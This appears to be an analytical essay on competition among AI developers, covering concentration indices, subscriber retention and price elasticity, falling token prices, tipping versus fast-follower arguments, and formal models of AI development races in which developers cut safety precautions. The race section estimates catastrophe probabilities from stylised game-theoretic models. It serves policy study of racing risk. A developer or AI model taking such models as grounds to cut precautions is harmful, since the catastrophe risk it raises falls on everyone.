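In April 2026, 2.9% of US consumers paid for at least one major AI service, according to card payment data in *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's customers made up 2.4% of consumers, or about 83% of those who paid for any of these services, and Anthropic's made up 0.5%. If neither Google nor xAI had more subscribers than Anthropic, these figures imply an index for paid subscriptions between about 4,300 and 7,150, far above the 1,800 threshold. Yet the paper concludes that providers face strong competitive pressure and will find it hard to keep prices up.

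Both findings can be true, because market share measures where customers are now, while market power depends on how many would leave if the price rose.

### Better products or weak competition

In 1973 the economist Harold Demsetz raised the general objection that an industry can become concentrated because its leading firms have lower costs or better products. High concentration and high profits can therefore appear together even where competition works well. Carl Shapiro made the same point about the recent US economy in his 2019 article, cited earlier.

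Suppose, for example, that buyers buy 100 − P units at a price of P dollars and that two firms compete as in Cournot's model.

| | Price | HHI | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, each with a marginal cost of $40 | $60 | 5,000 | 33% |
| One of them cuts its cost to $10 | $50 | 6,800 | 68% |
| The two firms merge, and the cost stays at $40 | $70 | 10,000 | 43% |

The cost cut raises the index by 1,800 points and saves buyers $10 a unit. The merger also raises the index, but buyers pay $10 more. Average margins don't show which change hurts buyers either, since they are higher after the cost cut than after the merger.

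In another 2019 article, Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton applied this criticism to decades of research that compared prices or profits across more and less concentrated industries. Concentration is itself a result of costs, product quality and entry, so such comparisons can't isolate its effect. The economists recommended studying one industry at a time and estimating its demand and costs directly.

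Demsetz also proposed a test for collusion. If the big firms in an industry collude to keep prices high, the small firms benefit too, because they can charge nearly as much. He found that large firms earned more in concentrated industries but small firms did not, which suggested that the large firms were more efficient rather than colluding.

A rough version of this test is possible for AI. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied prices and use on the routing platform OpenRouter, along with business customers' use on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It found that open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same benchmark score. The closed developers' high prices therefore don't lift everyone else's, which is some evidence against a general lack of competition. The evidence isn't conclusive, because any company with enough chips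 can host an open-weight model, and competition among hosts would push its price towards cost whatever the closed developers charged.

### Concentration as a screen for mergers

Merger thresholds are still useful despite these objections. An agency can't estimate demand and costs for every proposed merger, so it needs a simple way to choose which ones to examine closely. In a 2022 article, Volker Nocke and Michael Whinston found theoretical and empirical support for screening mergers by the change in the HHI, and argued that an agency could ignore the level of the HHI when judging whether a merger would raise prices.

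Cournot's model shows why. In an example where the price is $100 and the elasticity of demand is 2, two firms with 20% of the market each want to merge. Each firm's margin is 0.2/2 = 10%, so its marginal cost is $90. The merged firm, with 40% of the market, would have a margin of 20%, so its marginal cost would have to fall to $80 to keep the price at $100. The merger therefore raises the price unless it cuts marginal cost by at least 11%. The other firms' shares don't enter the calculation, so it makes no difference whether the other 60% belongs to one rival or to fifty.

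The required saving is smaller when the merging firms are smaller. Two firms that each have 7.1% of the market would raise the index by 100 points, the current limit, if they merged, and would need to cut their costs by 3.7%. Nocke and Whinston also argued that the 2010 thresholds, then still in force, might allow many mergers that hurt consumers. The agencies lowered the thresholds in 2023.

Such a screen catches little of what has happened among AI developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic reached their present size mainly by winning customers. Some large companies have also taken over a rival's staff without buying the rival, in deals that Korinek and Vipra call "acquisitions-by-proxy". In March 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI as part of a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai.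 Even if an agency treated such a deal as a merger, the index would rise by only 30 points if the buyer had 30% of the market and the target had 0.5%. Current shares can't measure any harm from these deals, which would be the loss of a company that might have grown into a serious competitor.

### What consumers do when prices or models change

Egan and colleagues come closest to the kind of study that Berry, Gaynor and Scott Morton recommend. Their records, from the payments company Fiserv, cover 174 million consumers and 114 billion card transactions between January 2021 and April 2026. They kept only the months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, to be reasonably sure of seeing that person's main card. That left 82 million consumers (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). The share who pay for AI is in line with *A handful of American households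 pay for AI* (Bisaha, 2026), which put it at 3% of US households.

Subscribers leave quickly. Between 20% and 45% are still paying after a year, depending on the provider. Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*, gives these figures for people who subscribed for the first time:

| Time since first payment | Still paying OpenAI | Still paying Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 77% | about 65% |
| 3 months | 65% | about 50% |
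| 6 months | 55% | about 40% |
| 12 months | about 45% | about 30% |

In the same data, Netflix and Spotify keep about 70% of their subscribers for a year. But low retention is weaker evidence of competition than it seems. OpenAI loses 55 of every 100 new subscribers within a year, 23 of them in the first month. About 82% of those who stay for six months stay for twelve. This pattern would also appear if many people tried a paid plan, decided it wasn't worth the money and went back to the free version.

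The timing of customers' switches between providers is better evidence. *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the rate at which people switched to that company or renewed with it rose by about 25% that month and 23% the next. Anthropic's share of consumers tripled between January and April 2026, after it released Claude 4.6. Many customers evidently notice when a rival improves and are willing to switch.

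Egan and colleagues then estimated a model of demand. The main difficulty was explaining why some people pay for two services. Someone might subscribe to both ChatGPT and Claude because they like AI in general, or because having one makes the other more useful. The services compete for the same enthusiasts in the first case but help each other's sales in the second. The economists separated the two explanations by following the same people over several years. They found that people differ a lot in how much they value AI but much less in which provider they prefer. The estimated correlation between a person's taste for OpenAI and for Anthropic is 0.89. They also found that a subscription is worth less to someone who already has another, and increasingly so as the models' abilities converge.

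The estimated price elasticity is about −4.6. If that elasticity stayed constant, a 10% price rise would lose about 35% of paying users. The press reports give 46%, which comes from multiplying the elasticity by 10%, a method that is exact only for very small price changes. Either loss would sharply reduce revenue.

An elasticity also implies a margin. A company that sets the price of a single product to maximise its current profit chooses a margin of 1 divided by the elasticity of its own demand. If −4.6 is the response to one provider's own price, the margin is 1/4.6, or 22%. On a $20 plan, that corresponds to a marginal cost of $15.65. Keeping that cost fixed shows how the price would change if customers became more or less sensitive:

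| Elasticity of one provider's demand | Margin | Price of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 12.5% | $17.89 |
| −4.6 | 21.7% | $20.00 |
| −3 | 33.3% | $23.48 |
| −2 | 50% | $31.30 |

These prices are illustrative calculations from the single figure of −4.6, and Egan and colleagues' own model is much more detailed. The calculations also assume that the company cares only about current profit. A company trying to build its user base would charge less.

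The elasticity can overstate the competition between developers, because a person who cancels ChatGPT's paid plan over a price rise may move to free ChatGPT instead of a rival such as Claude. OpenAI controls the quality of the free version, so it could discourage that move by lowering the free limits when it raises the price. Suppose that 35 of every 100 subscribers leave after a price rise. The elasticity is the same whether 30 of them go to a rival or to free ChatGPT, but only the first case shows that OpenAI faces strong competition from other developers. Anyone using the elasticity to judge market power therefore also needs to know where the lost subscribers go.

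The value that people place on free chatbots makes this a real possibility. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports online choice experiments that measured how much money US adults would accept to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the mean was $124.50 but the median was $11.40, so the typical user would have little reason to buy a $20 plan even if only one company sold it. Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and 12 months gives about $172 billion a year. That suggests consumers are keeping a large part of the value that chatbots create, as Egan and colleagues expect, although a few people with very high valuations account for much of the total.

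The card data leave out business contracts and may miss subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's app stores. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumers provided about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 and about 20% of Anthropic's. At those percentages, the August run rates of $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic would include $24 billion and $13 billion from consumers, or 35% of the two companies' combined revenue. The best evidence on price sensitivity therefore covers roughly a third of what they sell, and only the American part of that. Two of the four economists have ties to Fiserv, a payments company, one as a paid consultant. The consultant states that Fiserv did not direct the study, and the company has no obvious interest in how competitive AI looks.

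Business customers may also matter more than consumers for the wider economy. Athey and Scott Morton, in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model AI as an input that a country's firms import for a fee. In their model, firms that adopt AI cut their costs and displace some workers, whose wages fall, while the fees go abroad. A supplier with market power could raise those fees without changing the price of a consumer subscription.

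### How businesses choose models

The evidence on businesses is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found rapid turnover among the most-used models on OpenRouter. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50% in early 2025. Google then overtook it and reached just over 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI took share from both after releasing a coding model in late August. The ten most-used models in December 2025 had about 60% of tokens that month, and none had existed in February.

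Individual businesses seem much less inclined to move between models. In the Azure data, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% two years later. But most of these firms still sent more than 90% of their work to one model. Demirer and colleagues think they were mostly experimenting with the others.

A firm might send 95% of its work to one model because that model is the best, and move all of it when a better one comes out. Another firm might stay with one model because moving would break its software. We can't tell these firms apart from a single month of data, so this isn't proof that businesses can't leave. Azure also didn't offer Anthropic's models at the time, so a firm that used OpenAI through Azure and Claude through Amazon would count as using only one model.

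New releases offer a better test of market power. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's main models hardly changed. These customers upgraded but stayed with Anthropic, which suggests some loyalty, and so some market power, that Egan and colleagues don't find among consumers. However, the comparison covers only the 20 days before and after the release, which may be too short for a business to test a rival's new model and rewrite its software.

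Demirer and colleagues also calculated an HHI for each type of use. Translation was the most concentrated category, with an index near 8,000, but it was also one of the cheapest. Customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimisation. People who need a translation don't need a frontier model, and one cheap model can account for nearly all translation use without its developer being able to charge more. The index for all uses together was well below the index for most single categories, so a developer can dominate one kind of work while having a modest share overall.

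Their elasticity estimate of −1.11 is much lower than the one for consumers, but it measures how daily traffic responds to price among companies that host the same open-weight model. Put into the margin formula, it would imply that these companies keep 90% of the price, which is hard to believe of firms selling an identical model. The estimate is probably low because customers don't react to prices from one day to the next. OpenRouter's own software also chooses the host for many requests, partly by price. The estimate is useful for predicting short-run traffic but not for judging market power.

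### Falling prices

The OECD's price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. The index adjusts for quality, so a better model at the same price counts as a price cut. Over the same period the number of developers in the OECD's data rose from 9 to 47, and the number of active models from 22 to 453.

A fall of that size is good for customers, but it doesn't show that developers have little market power, because their costs have been falling too. Suppose a million tokens cost $5 to produce and sell for $10, a margin of 50%. Two years later they cost $0.50 to produce and sell for $2. The price has fallen by 80%, but the margin has risen to 75%. In a fully competitive market, the price would have dropped to about $0.50.

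Direct evidence on margins is scarce. Korinek and Vipra wrote in November 2024 that, according to many observers, leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. They described the market as close to one in which firms undercut each other until the margin disappears. Their account is two years old and predates agents and most of the revenue growth.

Closed developers' pricing gives some reason to think that their margins have since widened. Demirer and colleagues found that these developers rarely change a model's price after launch and often introduce its successor at about the same price. In a given week, 1.8% of closed models' prices changed, compared with 5.5% for open-weight models. If better software and newer chips make a model cheaper to run while its price stays the same, the margin grows. How much it grows depends on costs that developers don't publish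 for each model.

Customers' bills are no better a guide to market power. The OECD points out that agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots. If the price per token falls by 80% and a task needs ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much as before, even though no developer has gained any power over the price.

### The case that the market will tip

A market tips when one firm, or a very small group, gets so far ahead that customers and investors stop backing the others. Korinek and Vipra see forces pushing AI toward tipping, even though they found fierce competition in 2024. The most important is the cost of training, which is the same whether a model has a thousand customers or a hundred million, while serving one more customer costs comparatively little. Training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 took an estimated $130 million of computing power, and spending on computing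 power for frontier models had been roughly tripling each year. One general model can also serve many industries, so its developer can spread the training cost over all of them.

The number of developers such a market can support depends on the cost of training compared with the size of the market. In a Cournot market with a straight-line demand curve and identical firms, let M be what a monopolist would earn before paying for training. Each of n firms then earns 4M/(n + 1)² before paying for training. Firms keep entering as long as this amount covers the cost of training. The figures in the table are invented.

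| Cost of training | What a monopolist would earn (M) | Number of firms | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 billion | $90 billion | 5 | 2,000 |
| $27 billion | $90 billion | 2 | 5,000 |
| $81 billion | $90 billion | 1 | 10,000 |
| $27 billion | $270 billion | 5 | 2,000 |

If training costs rise but the market doesn't grow, the number of firms it can support falls from five to two and then to one. If the market triples along with the cost, it can still support five. The rising cost of frontier models alone therefore doesn't determine how many firms can compete. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate grew about 3.5-fold between the end of 2025 and August 2026, while their spending on computing power was growing three- to fourfold a year. At least during those months, the market was growing faster than the cost of competing in it. OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing in the autumn, and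 a longer pause would mean that the cost was growing faster than the market.

The same model assumes fairly gentle competition. If customers see all the services as interchangeable and developers cut prices to the cost of serving one more customer, nobody earns anything towards the cost of training, and some developers have to leave the market. The low prices and easy switching that benefit consumers today could therefore make the market more concentrated later. Egan and colleagues' prediction that consumers will keep most of the benefit depends on several developers surviving on thin margins or on money from elsewhere.

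Scale may also help with data and hiring. Large technology companies have search records, emails and videos that no start-up can buy, and researchers like to work where chips are plentiful. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, still consider computing power the most significant bottleneck, two years after their first assessment.

Companies that already reach billions of people have a further advantage because they can connect an AI assistant to products those people use. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, describes how Google began connecting its Gemini chatbot to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search in early 2026. An assistant that can read years of someone's email is harder to replace than one without that information, even if a rival's model is slightly better. Google doesn't seem to have benefited much by April,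 since its retention rate was the lowest of the four providers. But the feature was only a few months old, and annual retention figures mostly describe people who subscribed before it existed.

The market could also become concentrated without any developer pulling ahead. In a November 2026 article, Wheeler warns of a financial bust that lets large firms absorb their rivals. Google and Microsoft can pay for AI out of profits from other businesses, while many smaller developers depend on investors. If investors withdrew, a developer with 30% of the market might buy one with 10%, which would add 600 points to the index. Under the merger guidelines, such a deal would normally be presumed illegal. But the companies could argue that the target would otherwise have gone out of business, and in a bust that would often be true.

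### The case for fast followers

An April 2026 article in the *Minnesota Law Review* argues that AI won't become a natural monopoly, because competitors can follow the leader at low cost. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at lower cost than two or more, such as a local water network. High training costs would create a natural monopoly only if every competitor had to pay them in full.

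Developers that follow the leaders usually face lower entry costs, because they can read published research and know which approaches worked. They can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. Open-weight models lower the cost of entry further, because a newcomer can start from someone else's finished model.

Fast followers limit how long a leader can charge more than they do. Suppose a developer spends $9 billion on a model and earns $1.5 billion a month above the cost of serving customers until a rival matches it. The developer needs a six-month lead to recover its investment. Since 2024, leads on Epoch AI's capability index have lasted about four months on average, which in this example would recover only $6 billion. No monopoly lasts in such a market, but it's not clear who would pay for the next frontier model. The argument against natural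 monopoly is strongest while investors are willing to cover such losses, which they may not always be.

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, ask whether a firm can keep control of the knowledge behind its innovations, and whether entrants need other assets that established firms can withhold. The fast-follower argument rests on the first question, holding that knowledge about how to build models leaks quickly. The argument for tipping relies more on the second, since a follower with an excellent model still needs chips, a data centre and a way to reach customers. The two arguments could both be right, in which case there would be many capable models, and most of the profit would go to the companies that run or distribute them.

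Developers can also make it harder for rivals to catch up. They can stop publishing their methods, block customers who seem to be copying a model's answers, or keep their best model from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview for two months. The OECD lists "self-improving AI capabilities" among the risks to competition, because a developer whose models speed up its own research could advance faster than others can copy it.

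*Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025), which combined a survey of business leaders with a review of the industry, gives the fast-follower side some support on data. It found little sign so far of the feedback loop that helped search engines, in which more users produce more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. Three of the four researchers work at Charles River Associates, a consultancy that advises companies in competition cases. The study of AI competition by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, also had industry funding. These companies would benefit if regulators concluded that the market needs no intervention, though that doesn't make either study wrong.

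### Observations that would separate the two

The two arguments lead to different predictions, though not about everything.

| | If the market tips | If followers keep it open |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Fall more slowly than costs, and rise when a rival leaves or drops behind | Fall about as fast as costs, with a premium for the newest model that soon disappears |
| Entry | Newcomers approach the frontier only with a large technology company's backing | Newcomers keep approaching it on much smaller budgets than the leaders' |
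| Switching | Retention rises, and a rival's better model attracts few customers | Customers continue to move when a better model comes out |

Low prices today are consistent with both views, because a developer that expects the market to tip has reason to charge little now, win as many customers as possible and raise prices later. The growing number of developers doesn't show which view is right either, since most of the OECD's 47 developers are far from the frontier.

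Price changes after a long lead would be much more informative. If one developer stayed clearly ahead for a year and its prices for a given quality kept falling with its costs, fears of market power would look exaggerated. If it raised prices and kept its customers, the case for tipping would be much stronger. The last developer to have such a lead was OpenAI in 2023, when the market was tiny.

It would also help to compare retention between customers who have connected an assistant to their email, files or company software and customers who haven't. Lisa cites a survey in which the median business software company kept 91% of its revenue from existing customers in 2025. If AI services for businesses approached that level while better models were available elsewhere, customers would probably be staying because leaving is hard. High retention at the developer with the best model would be weaker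 evidence of this, because customers might be staying for the model itself.

The evidence so far favours the fast-follower side for consumer subscriptions, where customers respond strongly to both price and quality. There is too little evidence to support either side for business customers, who provide most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue.

### A dashboard in place of one index

Aoki proposes replacing the single index with a dashboard of indicators read side by side. This approach is well suited to assessing AI developers. An HHI above 4,300 for consumer subscriptions looks alarming on its own, but much less so next to an elasticity of −4.6. For business customers, a moderate HHI by tokens could look reassuring until it was compared with retention rates and margins.

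A dashboard of six indicators is harder to apply than a single threshold, though. A court can check whether a merger takes the index above 1,800, and companies can work out in advance whether theirs will. If the six indicators disagree, a developer's lawyers will cite falling prices while its critics cite its market share. One remedy is to decide beforehand which combination would count as a warning, such as a rising share for the largest developer together with rising retention and prices that fall more slowly than costs.

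Cost is the hardest of these to measure. Estimating the margin on a particular model requires knowing the cost of the computing power used to run it, which developers have good commercial reasons to keep secret. Their company-wide accounts are of limited help because they combine old models with new ones and subscriptions with business contracts.

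## Concentration and the AI race

Developers race when each one cuts precautions to stop a rival from getting ahead. In most formal models of such races, the danger depends mainly on how close the leading developers are and how much each would mind losing, and the HHI measures neither. Formal models also partly support the idea that racing is more likely in a less concentrated industry, where each company has more rivals to fear.

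### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a model, which later researchers have extended, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

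The payoffs are:

- 1 for a team whose own AI works
- 1 − e for a team if a rival's AI works
- 0 for everyone after a disaster

The number e measures the hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability μ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is enough to overtake any rival if μ is below 1 but usually not if μ is 5.

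In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If the teams know each other's capabilities, only the best two matter. Let Δ be the gap between them. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it concedes, it expects (1 − e) × s. The leader can therefore raise its safety until the two are equal:

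s − Δ = (1 − e) × s, so s = Δ/e

If Δ/e, the ratio of the leader's lead to the hostility between competitors, is more than 1, the leader takes full precautions. The winner is safer when its lead is bigger and hostility is lower.

### Two teams and five

If two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and a hostility of 0.5, the leader's safety is (0.8 − 0.6)/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to catch up, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.2. It gets the same payoff by conceding (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2), so it has no reason to try.

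If three more teams enter, with capabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the gap between the best two teams shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Of the three entrants, only the team at 0.7 causes these changes.

The gap between the two most capable teams is usually smaller when there are more teams. With n teams, it averages μ/(n + 1). When μ is 1, that is a third for two teams and a sixth for five. The next table gives the chance of disaster, averaged over all possible capabilities and calculated from the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues. It also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that don't know even that.

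| Setting | Teams | Know no capabilities | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| μ = 5, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| μ = 5, e = 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 21.9% |

Teams that know nothing all choose the same safety level. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds a risk x of disaster. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(e × n), capped at 1. In every row, teams are safest when they know nothing, because no team learns that it is behind or that a rival is close.

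The last two rows, for teams that know only their own capability, show the exception to the rule that more teams are more dangerous. Such a team chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), so it takes risks only if its capability is below en − e + 1, which is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five. The most capable team wins, so the winner takes risks only if every team is below this limit. The chance of that is (1.5/5)² = 9% with two teams and (3/5)⁵ = 7.8% with five. The average risk in those cases is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, which gives the 3.0% and 1.3% in the table. With a hostility of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once μ is above about 3.8.

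Nobody has measured μ or e for AI, so these percentages are useful only for comparing cases. The model also assumes that the race has a single finish line and that only the winner's precautions matter. Both assumptions are doubtful for companies that release new AI systems every few months.

### Luck and secrecy

In the original model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states compete, and the chance that the one with the higher score wins is

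1/(1 + exp(−m × lead))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, the stronger side wins 52% of the time if m is 1 and 65% of the time if m is 6. As m grows without limit, it always wins, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because a given cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. Two rivals who can see each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety. In one example, with μ at 1.44 and hostility at 0.9, openness makes the race safer when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

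One of their historical cases shows how a mistaken belief can drive a race. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits only loosely because the main danger from missiles was war rather than an accident during development.

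Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, each side gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. Their formula for states that know neither their own capability nor their rival's implies that, with hostility at 0.9, each side chooses 45% less safety when both contribute equally to the risk than when only the winner does, unless it would have taken full precautions anyway. This version seems closer to AI development, because every developer trains and tests its own models.

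### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie

A developer that falls behind could give up or become reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper on races between states, examines the second possibility. In its model, knowledge grows over time, and in every period each side decides whether to wait, deploy a weaker system that it understands well, or deploy the strongest system it can build. The strongest system is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster.

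*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a tie between rivals can be safer than a gap. Two equally advanced rivals may both use a weaker, safer version of their technology, since neither needs to take the greater risk. A follower has no safe version that is good enough, so if it is hostile and its best technology has a fair chance of success, it deploys early despite the risk. If the follower is only moderately hostile or is much weaker, it waits until it catches up, which makes the gap safer than the tie.

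The disagreement with Armstrong and colleagues comes from different assumptions about what a follower can gain by taking risks. In their model, a large gap makes trying to overtake not worthwhile, so the follower concedes. If luck helps decide the winner, a follower can win from behind and has a reason to try. The gap of a few months between today's top AI developers could fit either description.

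The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea of a reckless follower. Pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices immediately brought faster progress and more money, but built up a risk capped at 10, 60 or 90%, depending on the group. The paper concludes that early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind can all produce unsafe choices, in addition to people's attitudes to risk. However, the risk in the experiment fell on the person who took it. In an AI race the worst risks would also fall on everyone else, which gives a developer less reason to be careful.

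### When safety research backfires

Making a technology safer can make people use it more recklessly. In a hypothetical example, two developers avoid their strongest model because it has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and use a weaker one with a 5% chance. Safety research then cuts the strong model's risk to 12%. If they switch to the strong model as a result, the risk of disaster rises from 5% to 12%. If the research had cut the risk to 4%, the switch would have made everyone safer.

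Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in their model of a race. In one example with low hostility, if the strongest version's risk per attempt is above about 20%, neither side uses it while one is ahead, and both choose the weaker version if they draw level. If the risk is below about 17%, both sides always deploy the strongest version they have. Research that lowered the risk from 21% to just under 17% would therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. The effect is less likely between very hostile rivals, because they would deploy the dangerous version anyway.

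A partial offset may be more common than a complete reversal. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers that divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Following a published scenario, Gan assumes that at full speed this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the risk to 63% if nobody sped up, but the developers in the model do speed up, so it falls only to 66%.

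### Competition and innovation

Economists have long asked whether competition speeds up innovation in ordinary industries. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues studied 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. As competition increased, innovation first rose and then fell, forming an upside-down U.

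Their explanation depends on the technology gap between firms. Two firms with equally good technology earn little when competition is fierce, so each has a strong reason to innovate and get ahead. A firm that is far behind gains little from catching up if it would then face fierce competition, so it tries less. The first effect dominates when competition is weak and the second when it is strong. To check that innovation wasn't causing the changes in competition, they used privatisations, the European single market and competition investigations, which changed competition for other reasons, and the curve kept its shape. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, by Griffith and Van Reenen, reviews the large literature that followed.

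Aghion and colleagues avoided the HHI because many of the companies sold abroad, so shares of the British market would have been misleading. Instead, they subtracted the average profit margin from 1, so a value of 1 means perfect competition. Based on their published coefficients, innovation peaks at about 0.95, which is a margin of 5%.

AI is hard to place on this curve. The price sensitivity of consumers suggests a margin of about 22% on a subscription, which would put developers on the side where more competition speeds up innovation. But Aghion and colleagues used operating profit after the cost of capital. Anthropic expected to lose more than its entire revenue in 2025, so it would score about 2.2 on their measure even before depreciation, far beyond the end of the scale. Heavy spending on future models can cause such a loss whether or not a company faces much competition.

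The study also treats faster innovation as a benefit, although in a race with shared risks it could be the source of the danger.

### One index and very different races

Gan's results show that the HHI is a poor indicator of racing. The developers in the model are identical, so the index depends only on how many there are. The table lists it alongside Gan's figures.

| Setting | HHI | Computing power spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
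|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 5,000 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers | 3,333 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four developers | 2,500 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, with arriving early half as decisive | 3,333 | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three, with arriving early twice as decisive | 3,333 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under one rule for all | 3,333 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

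In the first three rows, a lower index goes with more racing. In the four rows with an index of 3,333, the chance of catastrophe ranges from 6% to 81%.

Developers race harder when there are more of them because each bears the full loss from arriving later but counts only part of the harm its speed does to everyone. With three developers, a month's delay is worthwhile to a racing developer only if it cuts the accumulated hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Of this, 0.25 points come from preferring money sooner, 0.5 from ignoring the harm to the other two and 7.5 from the contest for the market. For the three developers jointly, a cut of 0.25 points would be enough, because one of them wins the market whenever they arrive. The required cut is 5.0 points with two racing developers and 10.6 with four.

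These figures depend on Gan's assumptions. Gan chose the 50% research share and then fitted the strength of the contest to produce it. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, and the contest explains less of the difference. Gan also assumes that the total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, developers may slow down as more enter, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

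Mergers that raise the HHI by the same amount can also change the risk of disaster in opposite directions. In one example, three developers each have a third of the market, with capabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 and a hostility of 0.5. By the formula s = Δ/e, the chance of disaster is 60%. If the second and third merge and reach 0.75, the leader's advantage shrinks to 0.05 and the risk rises to 90%. If the first and third merge and reach 0.9, the leader's advantage grows to 0.3 and the risk falls to 40%. Either merger raises the HHI from 3,333 to 5,556. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but of these two mergers, only the one that includes the leader lowers the risk.

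The lead in capability can also change much faster than market shares. Anthropic was 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI on Epoch AI's capability index at the end of July 2026 and 5 points ahead in early November. An index of computing power would probably have shown little of this change, because it moves only as fast as companies can install or rent chips. Firms in the two markets that both score 2,500 also needn't race in the way their shares suggest, because four firms with equal sales can have very unequal technology.

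Hostility is harder to observe than the lead. Owning part of a rival reduces it a little. If Google cared only about profit, its 13.4% stake in Anthropic would lower its hostility towards Anthropic from 1 to about 0.87. With Anthropic 0.2 ahead, the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 77%. Political rivalry or personal dislike between the people in charge could easily matter more, and market data don't measure either.

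### Agreeing on safety and agreeing on prices

A race to cut precautions can leave every developer worse off, so developers have a reason to agree not to run it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three were at OpenAI, list five conditions that make such cooperation easier:

- Developers trust each other.
- They gain a lot if everyone takes care.
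- A careful developer loses little if others are careless.
- A careless developer gains little if others are careful.
- Everyone loses a lot if nobody takes care.

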